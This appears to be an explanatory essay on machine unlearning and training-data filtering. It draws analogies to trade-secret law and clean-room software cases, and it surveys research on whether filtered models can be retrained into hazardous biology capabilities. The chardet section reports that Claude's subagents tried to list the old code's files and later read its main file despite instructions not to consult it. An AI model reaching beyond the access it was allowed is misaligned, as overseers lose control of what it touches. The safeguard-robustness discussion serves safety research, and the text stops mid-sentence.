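Exact unlearning is much stricter than the law it resembles. It requires a model to become what it would have been if it had never been trained on the data it is meant to forget. No court requires the equivalent of an engineer who leaves a company, and she may keep the general skill and knowledge she gained there. Yoon and colleagues give the example of a developer who trains a model, without permission, on worked mathematics solutions that another company's model wrote. The model becomes better at mathematics in general. If a model retrained without the solutions would lack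 this improvement, exact unlearning requires the developer to remove it, even if the model can no longer reproduce any of the solutions. A judge who applied the engineer's rule might let the model keep some of its new skill, but one more concerned with how the developer got the solutions might not.

The capability standard has the weakest legal counterpart. Inevitable disclosure also concerns what someone could do next, but it applies only where there is a secret belonging to someone else. No trade secret doctrine restricts an engineer merely for what she is able to do.

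### Why a hazardous capability's source does not matter

Trade secret law permits independent discovery, so two rivals who both know the resin's curing temperature have different rights if one found it by experiment and the other got it from a departing chemist. The wrong lies in how the second rival got the number, and a rule against independent discovery would give the first inventor a monopoly that only a patent is supposed to provide. It therefore makes sense for a court to spend most of a trial on where the knowledge came from.

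A model that can help make a biological weapon is just as dangerous if it worked the method out from ordinary textbooks as if it memorised a restricted paper. An evaluator who asks, as the courts do, where the knowledge came from will therefore sometimes get the wrong answer, and the error can be large.

Suppose a laboratory asks a developer to remove its 40 papers on handling a dangerous virus. The developer trains a new model without the papers, using a procedure that meets Cohen's definition. The remaining data include theses, review articles and online discussions that cover the same methods. On a test of hazardous knowledge, the old model scored 70% and the new one 69%. A comparable model that has seen none of this material scores 35%.

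The new model meets the standard for exact unlearning because the developer retrained it, so it also meets the standard for approximate unlearning with ε and δ both at zero. It meets Cohen's definition of safe to use, because it explains the methods in its own words and copyright doesn't protect methods. However, it fails the capability standard by 34 percentage points.

Approximate unlearning can even require a model to keep a dangerous ability. If 98% of retrained models could explain the procedure and 2% could not, then by the same arithmetic as before, no more than about 2.2% of unlearned models may be unable to explain it. A developer who removed the ability would therefore violate the guarantee.

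In some cases the developer could pass without doing anything. Triantafillou and colleagues point out that if a model has memorised nothing specific to the forget set, and the forget set had little effect on its other answers, the original model is already a good approximation of a retrained one. They also warn against using membership inference to check whether a dangerous ability has gone. The test might find no trace of the 40 papers in a model that can still answer questions on the subject well. Their own definition of unlearning instead compares the model with one trained without any examples of the unwanted behaviour, including examples that nobody put in the forget set. The model in the example would fail this comparison, but they acknowledge that developers may not be able to find every example, and that some general abilities come from so many kinds of data that there is no sensible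 set to leave out.

Removing the theses and discussions as well would help, but it might not be enough. *Connecting the Dots* (2024) tested whether language models could infer something that no training document stated. In one task, a model worked out from clues scattered across its training documents that an unnamed city was Paris, and could then answer further questions about it. The ability was unreliable, particularly in smaller models and for more complicated patterns. This offers some reassurance about models of that period, but less about the much stronger ones that followed. *Making LLMs Truly Forget* (2026) describes a stricter goal called deep unlearning, which requires that a fact can no longer be inferred from what the model retains. A model that forgets that Anna is Ben's mother but remembers that Ben is Anna's son has not met this goal. For a hazardous method, this goal raises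 the problem of high school chemistry again. The same gap appears in information theory, where *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) proves that complete filtering leaves a model with no information about the excluded sample, although safe data can still support the harmful task.

This creates a problem for the capability standard too, because a never-exposed baseline is defined by what it did not read. If a powerful model could work out the dangerous method from general science, the baseline would score highly, and another model could match it and still be dangerous. The comparison shows whether the developer has undone the effect of exposure, not whether the result is safe. An evaluator concerned with safety should therefore also set an absolute limit, such as a level of help to a novice that no model may exceed, however well the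 baseline does. When the baseline itself exceeds the limit, removing knowledge can't help any further, and the developer needs some other protection.

Source-based standards can also be too strict. A model may have learned to write clear tables from the 40 papers. Exact unlearning would require removing that influence too, which would take considerable resources and make no one safer.

### When the source does matter

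For privacy, copyright and trade secrets, a source-based standard is usually right because the complaint is about the use of particular material. If a hospital trained a model on a patient's records without her consent, the wrong was using her records. Bogen and colleagues suggest that removing them might be a complete remedy in a case like this, even if the model can still infer something about her from the records of people who did consent. A capability standard would be unfair to the developer here because it could require the model to lose ordinary medical knowledge that allows a good guess about one patient.

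Privacy law, however, sometimes covers inferred facts as well as recorded ones. California's regulators treat an inference about someone as her personal information when a business uses it to build a profile of her, even if the business never held a record stating the inferred fact.

In copyright, a developer might try to prove independent creation by retraining the model without the plaintiff's book and showing that it still produces the disputed passage. Bogen and colleagues call this reasoning tempting but incorrect. The remaining data may contain other copies of the book, or works based on it, in which case the passage still came from the plaintiff. A source-based standard is therefore only as reliable as the developer's search for copies and derivatives. Cohen's imaginary clean room excludes everything that stems from the work for this reason. Cohen also cites a related objection from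 three other scholars, that someone who copied a work cannot defend himself by saying he would otherwise have copied it from somewhere else. If the retrained model no longer produced the passage, that would be weak evidence too, because two models trained on the same data can give different answers by chance.

"Forgotten" needs to be defined just as carefully for trade secrets. If a company's confidential process ends up in a competitor's training data, the company can fairly demand that its documents stop influencing the competitor's model, but not that the model be unable to suggest a similar process it derived from published chemistry.

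Some material calls for both kinds of standard. If someone stole a laboratory's unpublished research on a dangerous virus and a developer trained a model on it, the laboratory would have a claim over the use of its files, and the public would be concerned about what the model could do. Retraining without the stolen files might satisfy the laboratory, but the evaluator would still have to test the new model's abilities.

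## Keeping engineers unexposed: clean-room procedure

A company that wants to sell a product compatible with a rival's can avoid most arguments about what its engineers remember by building the product in a clean room, with engineers who have never seen the original. Software companies do this mainly because of copyright, which protects how a program is written but not what it does. A competitor may therefore reproduce every function as long as it writes its own code.

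Engineers who have read the original may copy it without meaning to. Digital Law Online's *New Software from Old*, a section of a treatise on software law, gives the example of George Harrison. A court found that when he wrote "My Sweet Lord", he infringed the copyright in "He's So Fine", a song he had heard years before. Subjects in the Bjorks' experiment made a similar mistake when they took familiar names for famous ones.

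### The procedure

The Phoenix BIOS was the early industrial model for clean-room procedure. A BIOS is the built-in program that starts a computer and lets other software use its hardware. To make IBM-compatible computers, companies needed a BIOS that behaved like IBM's. But IBM had published the source code of its BIOS (the program text that programmers write and read) in a technical manual, so many of the programmers best suited to write a compatible one might already have read it. According to *Clean-room design*, an article in the online encyclopedia Knowledge (XXG), the makers of the Phoenix BIOS used a clean room as a precaution against a lawsuit.

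First, a team studies the original program and writes a functional specification, a document describing what the program does. This team may read the source code, take the finished program apart, or test how it behaves. If the specification is thorough, the builders have no reason to look at the original.

A reviewer, usually an intellectual property lawyer, then removes any protected expression from the specification. In the case of a BIOS, "report how much memory is installed" describes a function and can stay. A line-by-line account of how IBM's programmers arranged that routine would have to go, because the builders could copy IBM's code from it without ever opening the manual. (A similar leak can occur between AI models when a developer trains one on another's outputs.)

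A second team writes the new program using only the reviewed specification. Its members must not have seen the original code, which rules out both deliberate and unconscious copying. Digital Law Online recommends choosing people who have never seen any aspect of the original program.

The company also logs all contact between the teams, because someone who answers a builder's question informally could pass on a detail that the reviewer would have removed. Anvin (2026), a Linux developer writing on the kernel's mailing list, says that a clean-room procedure by definition requires a building team that "must be certified to have never seen the code", and that an outsider must be able to audit everything that passes between the teams.

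If the rival sues, the company will need records made during the clean-room work. The law firm Reed Smith says a clean room should produce such records. A court would probably want to see each builder's work history and signed statement of non-exposure, the specification with the reviewer's deletions, the written questions and answers, and logs of who opened which files. Dated drafts of the new code would also help, because people who work something out for themselves usually leave some false starts.

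A clean room keeps out the original's expression but deliberately lets its function through. That suits copyright, but it is a serious limitation elsewhere. If a specification included the resin company's secret curing temperature, the builders would be using the secret even though they had never seen the company's files. Reed Smith warns that a rewrite that avoids copyright liability may still lead to a trade secret claim. With a hazardous capability, the danger lies in the function. A reviewer who reworded a dangerous method would satisfy copyright law but still pass the method on, so the technical counterpart of a clean room has to keep out the method itself.

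### A clean room as an experiment

In the 1980s the Japanese company NEC sold processors that could replace Intel's 8086 and 8088. Intel accused NEC of copying its microcode, the instructions inside a processor that tell it how to carry out each command. Intel had no clean-room records to rebut. At trial it pointed to similar errors in the two versions, the unusual speed of NEC's work and inadequate documentation (Los Angeles Times, 1988). NEC replied that the hardware left its programmers little choice.

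NEC supported this with an experiment in which an engineer who was given the hardware, but neither company's microcode, wrote a third version. Tech Monitor reported that NEC considered the result very similar to Intel's code, while Intel saw significant differences. The judge, William Gray, found similarities to both companies' code and concluded that certain routines resembled each other because compatible chips had to do the same things.

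This evidence mattered because NEC, as the alleged infringer, had to show that there were few ways to write the microcode. In *NEC Corp. v. Intel Corp*, Gray (1989) held that copyright protects microcode and that the alleged infringer bears this burden. NEC met it, and Tech Monitor reported that Intel had failed to prove infringement. Intel had also forfeited its copyrights by allowing chips to be distributed without a copyright notice.

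NEC used its clean room to test what someone without access to the original code would have written, not to make the product. Of the clean rooms in these cases, it is the closest to a never-exposed baseline. Cohen's formal definition applies much the same test to a user of a language model. Because NEC's experiment relied on one engineer, it could show that similar code can be written without copying, but not how often that would happen. The two companies also disagreed about how similar the code was. An evaluator with enough computing power could train several never-exposed models and measure how much they vary.

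### Rewriting a contaminated product

Altai, a Texas software company, needed a clean room because it had already sold a product containing a competitor's code. The competitor, Computer Associates, had written a component called ADAPTER, which let one program run on three IBM operating systems. Claude Arney had worked on ADAPTER, and Computer Associates had let him take a copy of its source code home. When he left for Altai in January 1984, he took copies with him, knowing that this broke his employment agreements. He used them to write a similar component called OSCAR 3.4, and about 30% of its code came from ADAPTER. The trial judge found that nobody else at Altai knew about the copying until Computer Associates sued in August 1988 (Pratt, 1991, *Computer Associates International Inc. v. Altai Inc*).

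James Williams, who had recruited his old friend Arney, took charge of the repair on lawyers' advice. He excluded Arney from the work and had the ADAPTER code locked up. He gave the rewriting to Altai's eight other programmers, none of whom had helped to develop OSCAR. They could not see OSCAR 3.4 or talk to Arney. Williams gave each of them a brief description of the services the new code had to obtain from the operating system. He based these descriptions mainly on an Altai program older than OSCAR. The new version, OSCAR 3.5, took about six work-months.

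Williams was the weak point here. He never looked at the ADAPTER code, but he went through OSCAR with Arney to find out which parts were copied, then wrote the instructions for the new programmers. Computer Associates argued that these conversations had given him indirect access. An independent reviewer might have prevented this problem, but the ruling mentions none. Digital Law Online calls the arrangement a "limited clean room".

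Pratt avoided deciding whether the separation had worked. He assumed that Altai had access to ADAPTER, found that its staff had acted in good faith, and asked whether the finished program was substantially similar to the original. Altai had admitted that version 3.4 infringed, and it had to pay $364,444. For version 3.5, Pratt relied on Randall Davis, an MIT computer scientist whom the court had appointed as its expert. Davis scored the importance of each kind of similarity.

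| Part of the program | Weight | Finding for OSCAR 3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Code | 1,000 | Virtually no identical lines |
| Parameter lists (the information passed between parts of the program) | 100 | Copying not proved |
| Macros (single instructions that set off a series of operations) | 100 | Copying not proved |
| List of services required | 1 | Much overlap, largely dictated by function |
| Organisation chart | 0 | Too simple and obvious to matter |

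Code made up about five-sixths of the total weight, so rewriting it nearly settled whether version 3.5 infringed. Davis said he could not tell whether anyone had copied the parameter lists and macros to a significant extent. Computer Associates had the burden of proof, so this uncertainty favoured Altai, and the court held that version 3.5 did not infringe.

Walker (1992), writing for the Second Circuit, upheld the copyright ruling but reopened the trade secret claim. Pratt had dismissed that claim because he thought federal copyright law displaced it. He had also said he would have needed to examine the rewriting process in some detail if the claim had survived. Copyright law let him judge the product and set aside Williams's conversations with Arney, which might have been central in a trade secret case.

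A safety evaluator should be more reluctant than Pratt was to give a developer the benefit of the doubt. If nobody can tell whether a model still has part of a hazardous capability, approving it because nobody has proved it dangerous would put the risk on the public. The evaluator can reasonably ask the developer for better evidence.

Altai also had an advantage over AI developers because Arney could point to the sections he had copied, which nobody can do with a model's weights. Unlearning adjusts the contaminated weights, so it is closer to what Digital Law Online calls piecewise reimplementation, replacing a program's code one segment at a time. The treatise argues that the result may still infringe when none of the original code remains, much as a translated novel is still the author's novel. It suggests that only something like a clean room would avoid this risk.

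### When one illicit copy taints the work

Atari's dispute with Nintendo shows how a small amount of forbidden material can spoil otherwise lawful work. Nintendo's game console contained a program, 10NES, that made it reject cartridges Nintendo had not authorised. Atari wanted to make its own cartridges, so its engineers monitored the signals between the chips, then chemically peeled the chips and read the code under a microscope. Neither approach produced a working copy. In December 1987 Atari instead took a licence, which limited it to five new games a year, according to Patent Arcade's *Case*.

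Early in 1988 an Atari lawyer obtained the source code from the US Copyright Office by falsely stating that Atari was a defendant in a lawsuit and needed it. *Comparison of Atari and Sega as to Copyright Infringement by Reverse Engineering* (Tener, 1993) reports that Atari's engineers used the code to correct mistakes in their handwritten version of what they had read from the chips, which allowed them to write a program whose signals were "functionally indistinguishable" from Nintendo's.

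The Federal Circuit upheld an order against Atari in September 1992. The court considered that copying the code from the chips to understand it would have been fair use, a defence that allows some copying without permission. But Atari lost that protection to the extent that it had used the illicit source code. This was a preliminary ruling on what Nintendo was likely to prove, and it also rested on similarities between the two programs.

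A month later the Ninth Circuit sided with Accolade, which had bought a Sega console and three cartridges and converted their code into readable form. Accolade's staff wrote a manual describing what the console required, with no Sega code in it, and used the manual to make their own games. The court held that copying Sega's code to study it was fair use because Accolade had no other way to reach the unprotected parts of the program. Atari had also studied a rival's code to make compatible games, but unlike Accolade, it had lied to get the code.

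Atari's engineers had already done most of the work themselves and used the source code mainly to find their errors. With a hazardous capability, too, a few documents that correct mistakes could help a model, or a person using it, more than thousands on the general subject. A developer therefore cannot judge the risk from the forbidden material's share of the training data.

### Evidence, but not a legal requirement

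US law does not require a clean room. *Software Reverse Engineering and Cleanrooming, When Is It Infringement?* (Owens, 1993) explains that independent creation is a defence to copyright infringement. A clean room is a good way to prove it. Altai won on version 3.5 even though the judge assumed it had access. Anvin calls the clean room "the gold standard" but says it is not the only lawful way to rewrite software. A company without a clean room has to persuade the court by other means, such as comparing the two programs.

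### The chardet dispute

In March 2026, programmers began arguing over whether an AI model could replace the unexposed team. The dispute concerned chardet, widely used software that detects a text file's encoding, the scheme that turns its bytes into letters. Mark Pilgrim released it in 2006 under the LGPL, a licence that lets anyone use the software but requires modified versions to keep the same terms. Dan Blanchard, who had maintained chardet for more than 12 years, wanted it included in Python's standard library, which ships with the language, but the LGPL prevented this.

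Blanchard wrote a list of requirements and had Claude, Anthropic's AI model, build a new version from an empty code repository. He told it not to look at the existing chardet code or use any code under the LGPL. The rewrite took five days. On 2 March he released it as chardet 7.0.0 under the MIT licence, which allows almost any use, including in proprietary products. It was 41 times as fast as the previous version.

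Pilgrim objected two days later. He argued that calling the new version a complete rewrite was irrelevant because the maintainers had "ample exposure to the originally licensed code", and that using a "fancy code generator" gave them no additional rights (quoted in Willison, 2026, *Can coding agents relicense open source through a “clean room” implementation*).

Blanchard agreed that there had been no strict separation between people who knew the old code and people who wrote the new. He argued that a clean room is only a means of ensuring that new code does not derive from old code, and that he could show by measurement that his did not. JPlag, a plagiarism detector that ignores formatting and variable names, found a maximum similarity of 1.3% between versions 6.0.0 and 7.0.0. The matches came to 47 tokens, or small units of code, in routine passages such as import statements. Most earlier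 releases had scored above 80% against the release before them.

Maximum similarity is more informative than average similarity. Version 6.0.0 had an average similarity of only 3.3% to version 5.2.0 because Blanchard had added so much new material, but its maximum was 80%, and he acknowledges that it still derived from the old code. Both figures are low for version 7.0.0, which is strong evidence against line-by-line copying.

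The low score is weaker evidence against copying the design. Corbet (2026), in *The relicensing of chardet*, notes that a translation of chardet into another language such as Lisp would also score low, yet most people would still say it derived from the original. Blanchard replies that the design changed as well. The old program ran dozens of detectors side by side and chose the most confident, while the new one passes the text through 12 stages, each of which settles the answer or narrows the options. He also compared it with detectors written for Firefox and by Google, which share its general techniques. NEC made the same kind of argument, but Blanchard chose the comparisons himself and nobody wrote those detectors as a test.

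Blanchard's records were more useful than his first account, which said that Claude worked "with no access to the old source tree". He later published the full transcripts with a list of exceptions. On the first day, one of Claude's subagents (helpers that it starts for smaller tasks) tried two ways of listing the old code's files, and Blanchard blocked both. He himself told Claude to consult three old files that he had written or largely written. Two days after the main detection code was finished, subagents checking how some old settings worked read the old program's entire main file without being told to. Blanchard had written 510 of its 567 lines, and Pilgrim 32.

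None of this shows what Claude had learned in training. Blanchard asked it to describe chardet's design without looking anything up, and it reproduced much of the architecture, including how the old detectors tested each byte. It also got a formula wrong, left out several detectors and invented names for things that had none. Blanchard concludes that Claude knew the design thoroughly but was not a reliable copy of the code. This seems right, but a model's work may be influenced by more than it recites on request, just as the Bjorks' subjects could complete words they had been trying to forget.

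Lawyers who have commented publicly lean towards Blanchard. Richard Fontana, who co-wrote the third version of the LGPL, said he saw no basis for requiring chardet 7.0.0 to use that licence, since nobody had identified protected material that survived in it. Meeker, in *The Chardet Controversy*, thinks Blanchard is probably right about copyright. Some of the anger was about his keeping the project's name. ShiftMag's *License Laundering and the Death of Clean Room* argues that he should have released a separate project, and Blanchard accepts that a new name would have avoided most of the controversy. He kept the old one so that existing users would get the improvements automatically.

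The rewrite has stayed in place. On 24 March Blanchard moved it to 0BSD, an even more permissive licence, which he says avoids the question of whether anyone can own the copyright in AI-generated code. Version 7.7.0 followed on 18 October under the same name. In its description, *chardet 7.7.0*, Blanchard (2026) still maintains that no release since the rewrite derives from the original. No court had ruled on a case of this kind when he published his account of the rewrite.

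### Can a model serve as the clean team?

Meeker suggests that an AI model can act as a "neutral actor" between the people who write the specification and the people who build from it. That is hard to accept for chardet, because Claude could describe the old design from memory. Blanchard had told Claude not to use what it had learned, much as a company asks an engineer to ignore her last employer's secrets. By the ordinary definition, a model trained on the original code has been exposed to it, even if it is told not to use it.

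A model could be a better clean team than human engineers for code that was never public. A model learns from its training data and from its context, the text it is given while it works. A new session normally starts with an empty context, so a company could have one copy of a model study a private program and another build the replacement, with only the reviewed specification passing between them. Reed Smith raises this as an open question. The company would have a complete transcript of both sessions, which no human team could provide. The company would also have to block access to the original files, since Claude's subagents searched for them despite instructions.

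But the company also has to know that the original was not in the training data, and it usually has no way to check. Willison thinks Claude was very likely trained on chardet but notes that outsiders cannot confirm it. Even if they could, exposure alone would not show that the old code had shaped the new. The most direct test would repeat NEC's experiment by giving Blanchard's requirements to a comparable model trained without chardet or anything derived from it. If that model produced much the same program, the task would probably explain the similarities. Only someone able to train such a model could run this test, and they would first have to find every copy and description of chardet in the training data.

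## Keeping models unexposed: filtering the training data

Developers usually keep a model from being trained on specific material, such as the old chardet code, by leaving that material out of the training data. This is called data filtering, and it makes unlearning the material later unnecessary.

Filtering is attractive mainly because it acts early. According to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026), language models acquire most of their core knowledge during pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, when a developer runs trillions of tokens through them. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) ranks filtering among the most durable defences for open-weight models, because nobody who downloads a model can reactivate a capability it never had. People who download the model may still be able to teach it that capability, and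 researchers disagree about how hard that is.

### How a filter works

The developer first defines the domain, usually by collecting examples of text that belongs to it and of text from neighbouring subjects that the model should still learn. The developer then trains a classifier on these examples, a small model that scores every document in the training data by how likely it is to belong to the domain. Finally, the developer chooses a threshold and removes every document that scores above it.

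Any threshold lets some hazardous documents through and removes some harmless ones. Engineers track these errors with two fractions:

$$\text{recall} = \frac{\text{hazardous documents removed}}{\text{all hazardous documents}}, \qquad \text{precision} = \frac{\text{hazardous documents removed}}{\text{all documents removed}}$$

Suppose a million documents include 10,000 hazardous ones, and a filter removes 50,000 documents, 9,800 of them hazardous. The filter's recall is 98% and its precision is about 20%. The model will still train on 200 hazardous documents, and it will lose 40,200 harmless ones. A lower threshold would catch some of the 200 but remove more harmless text.

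A lawyer reviewing a clean-room specification makes similar decisions but can read the whole document. A training set contains hundreds of millions of documents, too many for anyone to read, so the developer has to estimate the filter's errors from a labelled sample.

Finally, the developer trains a model on the remaining data. To measure the filter's effect, the developer also needs a comparison model with the same design and amount of training, but trained on the unfiltered data. If the filtered model does worse than the comparison model on the hazardous subject and about as well on everything else, the removed documents probably account for the difference.

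### A filtered model and its twin

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) applied this whole procedure to dangerous biology. They trained a set of models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on 550 billion tokens. Most of the text came from web pages, with a larger share of scientific papers in the last 50 billion tokens. To define the domain, they used the 24,453 papers in the forget set for WMDP's biology questions.

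Their filter had two stages. The first flagged any document containing at least two terms from a list of 6,178, which caught about 8% of the web pages. To make the list, a language model extracted technical terms from about 15,000 of the papers, and the researchers dropped those that were too common in general biology. In the second stage, a classifier reviewed the flagged documents and cleared the ones it scored as harmless. At the threshold of 0.0105, a flagged document stayed out if the classifier gave any part of it more than about a 1% chance of being relevant. This removed about 5% of the documents from the last part of training. In another version, a threshold of 0.5 removed about 2%.

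The "strong" filter skipped the classifier and removed everything the first stage flagged. The "weak" filter used the classifier, but only for the last part of training. Even running both stages on all the data added less than 1% to the computation.

In a test on labelled documents, the list of terms caught 98% of the relevant ones, but only 44% of the documents it flagged were relevant. The 98% may be too high. The test drew all its ordinary web pages from those the list had already flagged, so it could not count relevant pages that the list missed because they used plainer language.

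| Test | Unfiltered | Strong filter | Weak filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| All WMDP biology questions | 52.8% | 39.9% | 41.2% |
| WMDP questions without a known shortcut | 43.2% | 34.7% | 33.9% |
| WMDP questions without visible options | 36.3% | 24.4% | 26.8% |
| Average of four general tests | 56.1% | 55.5% | 57.9% |

Random guessing would score about 25% on the first three tests, but O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on WMDP's biology questions. Three other language models all answered 405 of the questions correctly when shown only the options, so the second test leaves those questions out. The third test hides the options and checks which of the four answers the model rates as the most likely reply. On this third test, the strongly filtered model did no better than chance.

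The researchers tested whether the filtered models scored badly because the filter had removed practice with multiple-choice questions. They trained the unfiltered model and the weakly filtered one on almost 99,000 more documents in that format. Both gained about two percentage points on the questions without shortcuts, so the gap between them remained. This is good evidence that the weakly filtered model had learned less of the relevant biology.

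These models were weak, however. The researchers stopped training once the unfiltered model had passed 50% on WMDP's biology questions, while Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, an open-weight model of similar size, scores 72%. A stronger model might have inferred more from the documents that remained after filtering.

### Trying to teach the filtered model

O'Brien and colleagues then tried to teach the filtered models the knowledge they lacked by training them on the 24,453 papers twice, for a total of 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens. For comparison, they gave the same training to unfiltered models protected by circuit breaking, a safeguard that developers add after pretraining to scramble a model's internal processing of hazardous text. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much further training as such safeguards usually do.

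Even harmless training, on Wikipedia articles, quickly undid the circuit breaking, but it left the filtered models' scores on dangerous biology unchanged. This would be expected if circuit breaking only suppresses knowledge and filtered models have little to recover.

In an announcement from the University of Oxford, Casper said that the filtered model "had no basis for acquiring dangerous capabilities, even after further training attempts". He and his colleagues are more careful in the paper. They report resistance up to a fixed training budget, and they acknowledge that 10,000 steps is not very many, since anyone able to run 100 could probably run thousands. They suggest that an attacker's main difficulty may be finding good training material. WMDP's datasets and questions, which are a fairly harmless substitute for dangerous material, cost more than $200,000 to make.

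Filtering did not stop a model from using information in its prompt. The researchers had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers. The filtered models answered well when the prompt included the abstract, as did the unfiltered model. Adding circuit breaking to a filtered model made it much worse at using the abstract, so the two safeguards work well together. But no combination worked when the researchers both trained the model further and supplied the abstract.

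This weakness could be useful for a model that stays on its developer's servers. The developer could connect the filtered model to a database of the missing material only for vaccine researchers and other trusted users.

Filtering also seems to work better for facts than for attitudes. O'Brien and colleagues tested two smaller models from another team, one trained on data without toxic and harmful text. The filtered model was only slightly harder to retrain into complying with harmful requests, and it was easier to corrupt with a few examples in the prompt. The researchers suspect this is because complying with a harmful request doesn't require precise knowledge, while technical facts appear in only a small share of documents, which a filter can remove.

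### Filtering words instead of documents

A document filter has to keep or delete a whole article, even one about growing vegetables indoors that mentions salmonella once. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed individual tokens instead. They had reason to think short passages matter, because GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, picked up some French from English web pages with occasional French phrases.

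Their models had between 61 million and 1.8 billion weights, too few to show any dangerous ability, so they used medicine as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge and tried to remove it while preserving biology. To label tokens, they used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks down a language model's internal activity into features that people can often describe in words. They chose 600 features related to medicine and counted a token as medical if it strongly activated at least two of them. They then extended the label to neighbouring tokens that activated these features more weakly, so that the filter would remove "insert the catheter" and not just "catheter". Running this tool on the whole training set would have taken too much computation, so they used its labels to train a small classifier.

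They chose the threshold that gave the best balance between precision, P, and recall, R, as measured by

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P + R}$$

The classifier reached an F₁ of 0.894 out of a possible 1 on web pages. Rathi and Radford then tried two ways of filtering out the medical tokens. Masking keeps the model from being trained to predict a medical token, but the model can still use it as context for the words that follow. Removal also replaces the token with a placeholder, so the model never sees it.

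Token filtering weakened the models in medicine as much as document filtering did, with less harm to their abilities in biology. The effect also grew with model size. At 1.8 billion weights, an unfiltered model would have needed only about 1/7,000 of the training computation to predict medical text as well as the model trained with the medical tokens removed, and about 1/30 to match the one trained on filtered documents.

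Restoring the lost ability took much less effort than one would expect from those figures. Rathi and Radford trained their 1.8-billion-weight models further on medical papers until each predicted medical text as well as an unfiltered model. They compared the filtered models with one that had undergone unlearning with RMU, the method Li and colleagues had tested on WMDP. The model with document filtering needed 1.5 times as many tokens as the RMU model, the one with masking 3 times as many, and the one with token removal 13 times as many.

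Document filtering has a much smaller advantage here than the tenfold one O'Brien and colleagues reported. The two teams used different subjects, safeguards and measures of success, so neither figure is a general estimate of how durable filtering is. A 7,000-fold handicap in pretraining gave only a 13-fold advantage over RMU in further training, so how much a model lost through filtering is a poor predictor of how long it will take to teach it the filtered material.

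Labelling errors also make filtering less effective. When Rathi and Radford flipped some of the classifier's labels at random, the first few errors caused most of the loss. Lowering the threshold for removing text could make up for a poor classifier, provided that the model was large enough to learn its other subjects from the remaining text. They also warn that a much larger model might learn a dangerous ability from a few examples that the filter missed.

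A classifier of this kind finds text about a subject, which isn't always the text that most improves a model's ability. *Bergson* (2026) tried to measure the difference by training O'Brien's strongly filtered model on 130 million tokens, mostly from the WMDP papers, and estimating how much each token improved the model's answers to questions about dangerous biology. Repeating the training without the most influential 10% of tokens raised the model's loss on those questions by 0.062, compared with 0.003 when a random 10% was left out. A filter based on influence might protect more while removing less text, but the developer would first have to train a model on the hazardous text to find out which parts mattered.

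### Filtering viruses out of protein models

*The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) studies filtering in a domain that is easier to define. Protein language models learn from the amino acid sequences of proteins, and biologists use them for tasks such as predicting a mutation's effect. Developers usually release them with open weights, and some leave viral data out of the training set as a precaution. Public databases already record which organism a protein comes from, so the researchers did not have to train a classifier.

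The models ranged from 8 million to 3 billion weights, and the filters removed different amounts of their training data. The narrowest filter excluded proteins from viruses that infect humans, which made up 0.11% of the entries. The widest excluded all viral proteins and their close relatives in other organisms, which made up 4.8%.

Filtering hurt the larger models more. The researchers scored predictions about mutations by their correlation with laboratory results. On viral proteins, the largest model beat the smallest by 0.196 without filtering, but by only 0.071 when viral proteins were excluded from the training data. On other proteins, filtering barely changed the gap, which was 0.232 without it and 0.231 with it. The effect varied a lot among virus families, and retroviruses were the only family for which the researchers could be confident that filtering had made the largest model's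 predictions worse.

The protection was cheap to undo. When the researchers trained the filtered models on the missing sequences, even the largest one matched its unfiltered counterpart after the equivalent of 12 to 20 hours on a single H100, a high-end AI chip, at an estimated cost of $47 to $79. They estimate that one of O'Brien's 305-million-token training runs would cost about $50, so computing costs are not much of an obstacle in either case. They also describe that run as enough to restore the lost performance, although O'Brien and colleagues report that their models withstood that amount of training.

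Larger protein models took more computation to restore. A model with 150 million weights needed 0.29 to 0.44 exaFLOPs (one exaFLOP here is a billion billion calculations), one with 650 million needed 4.1 to 4.6, and one with 3 billion needed 14 to 24. Most of the increase comes from the extra computation a bigger model needs to process each token, but the bigger models also needed more tokens.

Rathi and Radford found that larger models needed less further training as a proportion of their pretraining, but Maiwald and colleagues found that they needed more. The results may differ partly because Rathi and Radford gave their larger models more pretraining data, whereas all the protein models trained on the same amount. Maiwald and colleagues also trained only one model for each combination of size and filter, so chance could have affected the trend.

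The largest filtered model regained some of its lost ability when the researchers trained it on laboratory results for non-viral proteins alone. Its average correlation on viral proteins rose from 0.141 to 0.214, closing 63% of the original gap with the unfiltered model, although the unfiltered model also improved with the same training and stayed well ahead. A developer who removes a subject from the training data may therefore unintentionally restore part of the model's ability in it by later training on a related subject.

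### Why a model with no information can learn quickly

Casper's claim that a filtered model has "no basis" for a dangerous capability seems natural, because a model that contains nothing about a subject ought to be slow to learn it. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, by Rosati, Carbo and colleagues, argues that this does not follow. They use mutual information, a measure that is zero when knowing one thing tells you nothing about another. If a harmful dataset plays no part in training and is independent of the data that do, then

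$$I(D_H; \Theta) = 0$$

where D_H is the harmful dataset and Θ is the finished model's weights. Someone who inspected the weights would learn nothing about what that dataset contained.

The speed of learning depends on something else, which is how much the model's answers change when training adjusts the weights. Rosati and colleagues illustrate this with a model that has a single weight, *a*. The input *x* is either 1 or −1, the output is *ax*, and the right answer is always *x*. When *a* is 0, every output is 0, so the model gives no clue to the right answers. The loss and its gradient are

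$$L(a) = \tfrac{1}{2}(a-1)^2, \qquad L'(a) = a - 1$$

At *a* = 0 the gradient is −1, so one training step of size 1 moves *a* to 1, and the model then gets every answer right. One step is enough, even though the model began with no information about the answers, because the input already contained everything the task required.

General knowledge can do the same for a real model. In another of their experiments, a small language model with ordinary pretraining learned a new task, telling two kinds of news story apart, in about 75 updates. The same model with random weights failed to learn it in 1,000 updates. Similarly, a chemist who has never seen a rival's process could learn it much faster than someone who has never studied chemistry.

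The other half of the argument is that two models can give identical answers but learn at different speeds. In a language model, attention layers determine how much each word influences the others. They multiply numbers computed with one set of weights, the query weights, by numbers computed with another, the key weights. Doubling all the query weights and halving all the key weights leaves the products unchanged, so the model's outputs also stay the same.

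Training, however, adjusts the two sets separately. Take a single query weight *q* and a single key weight *k*. A small training step changes *q* in proportion to *k*, and *k* in proportion to *q*, so their product changes in proportion to

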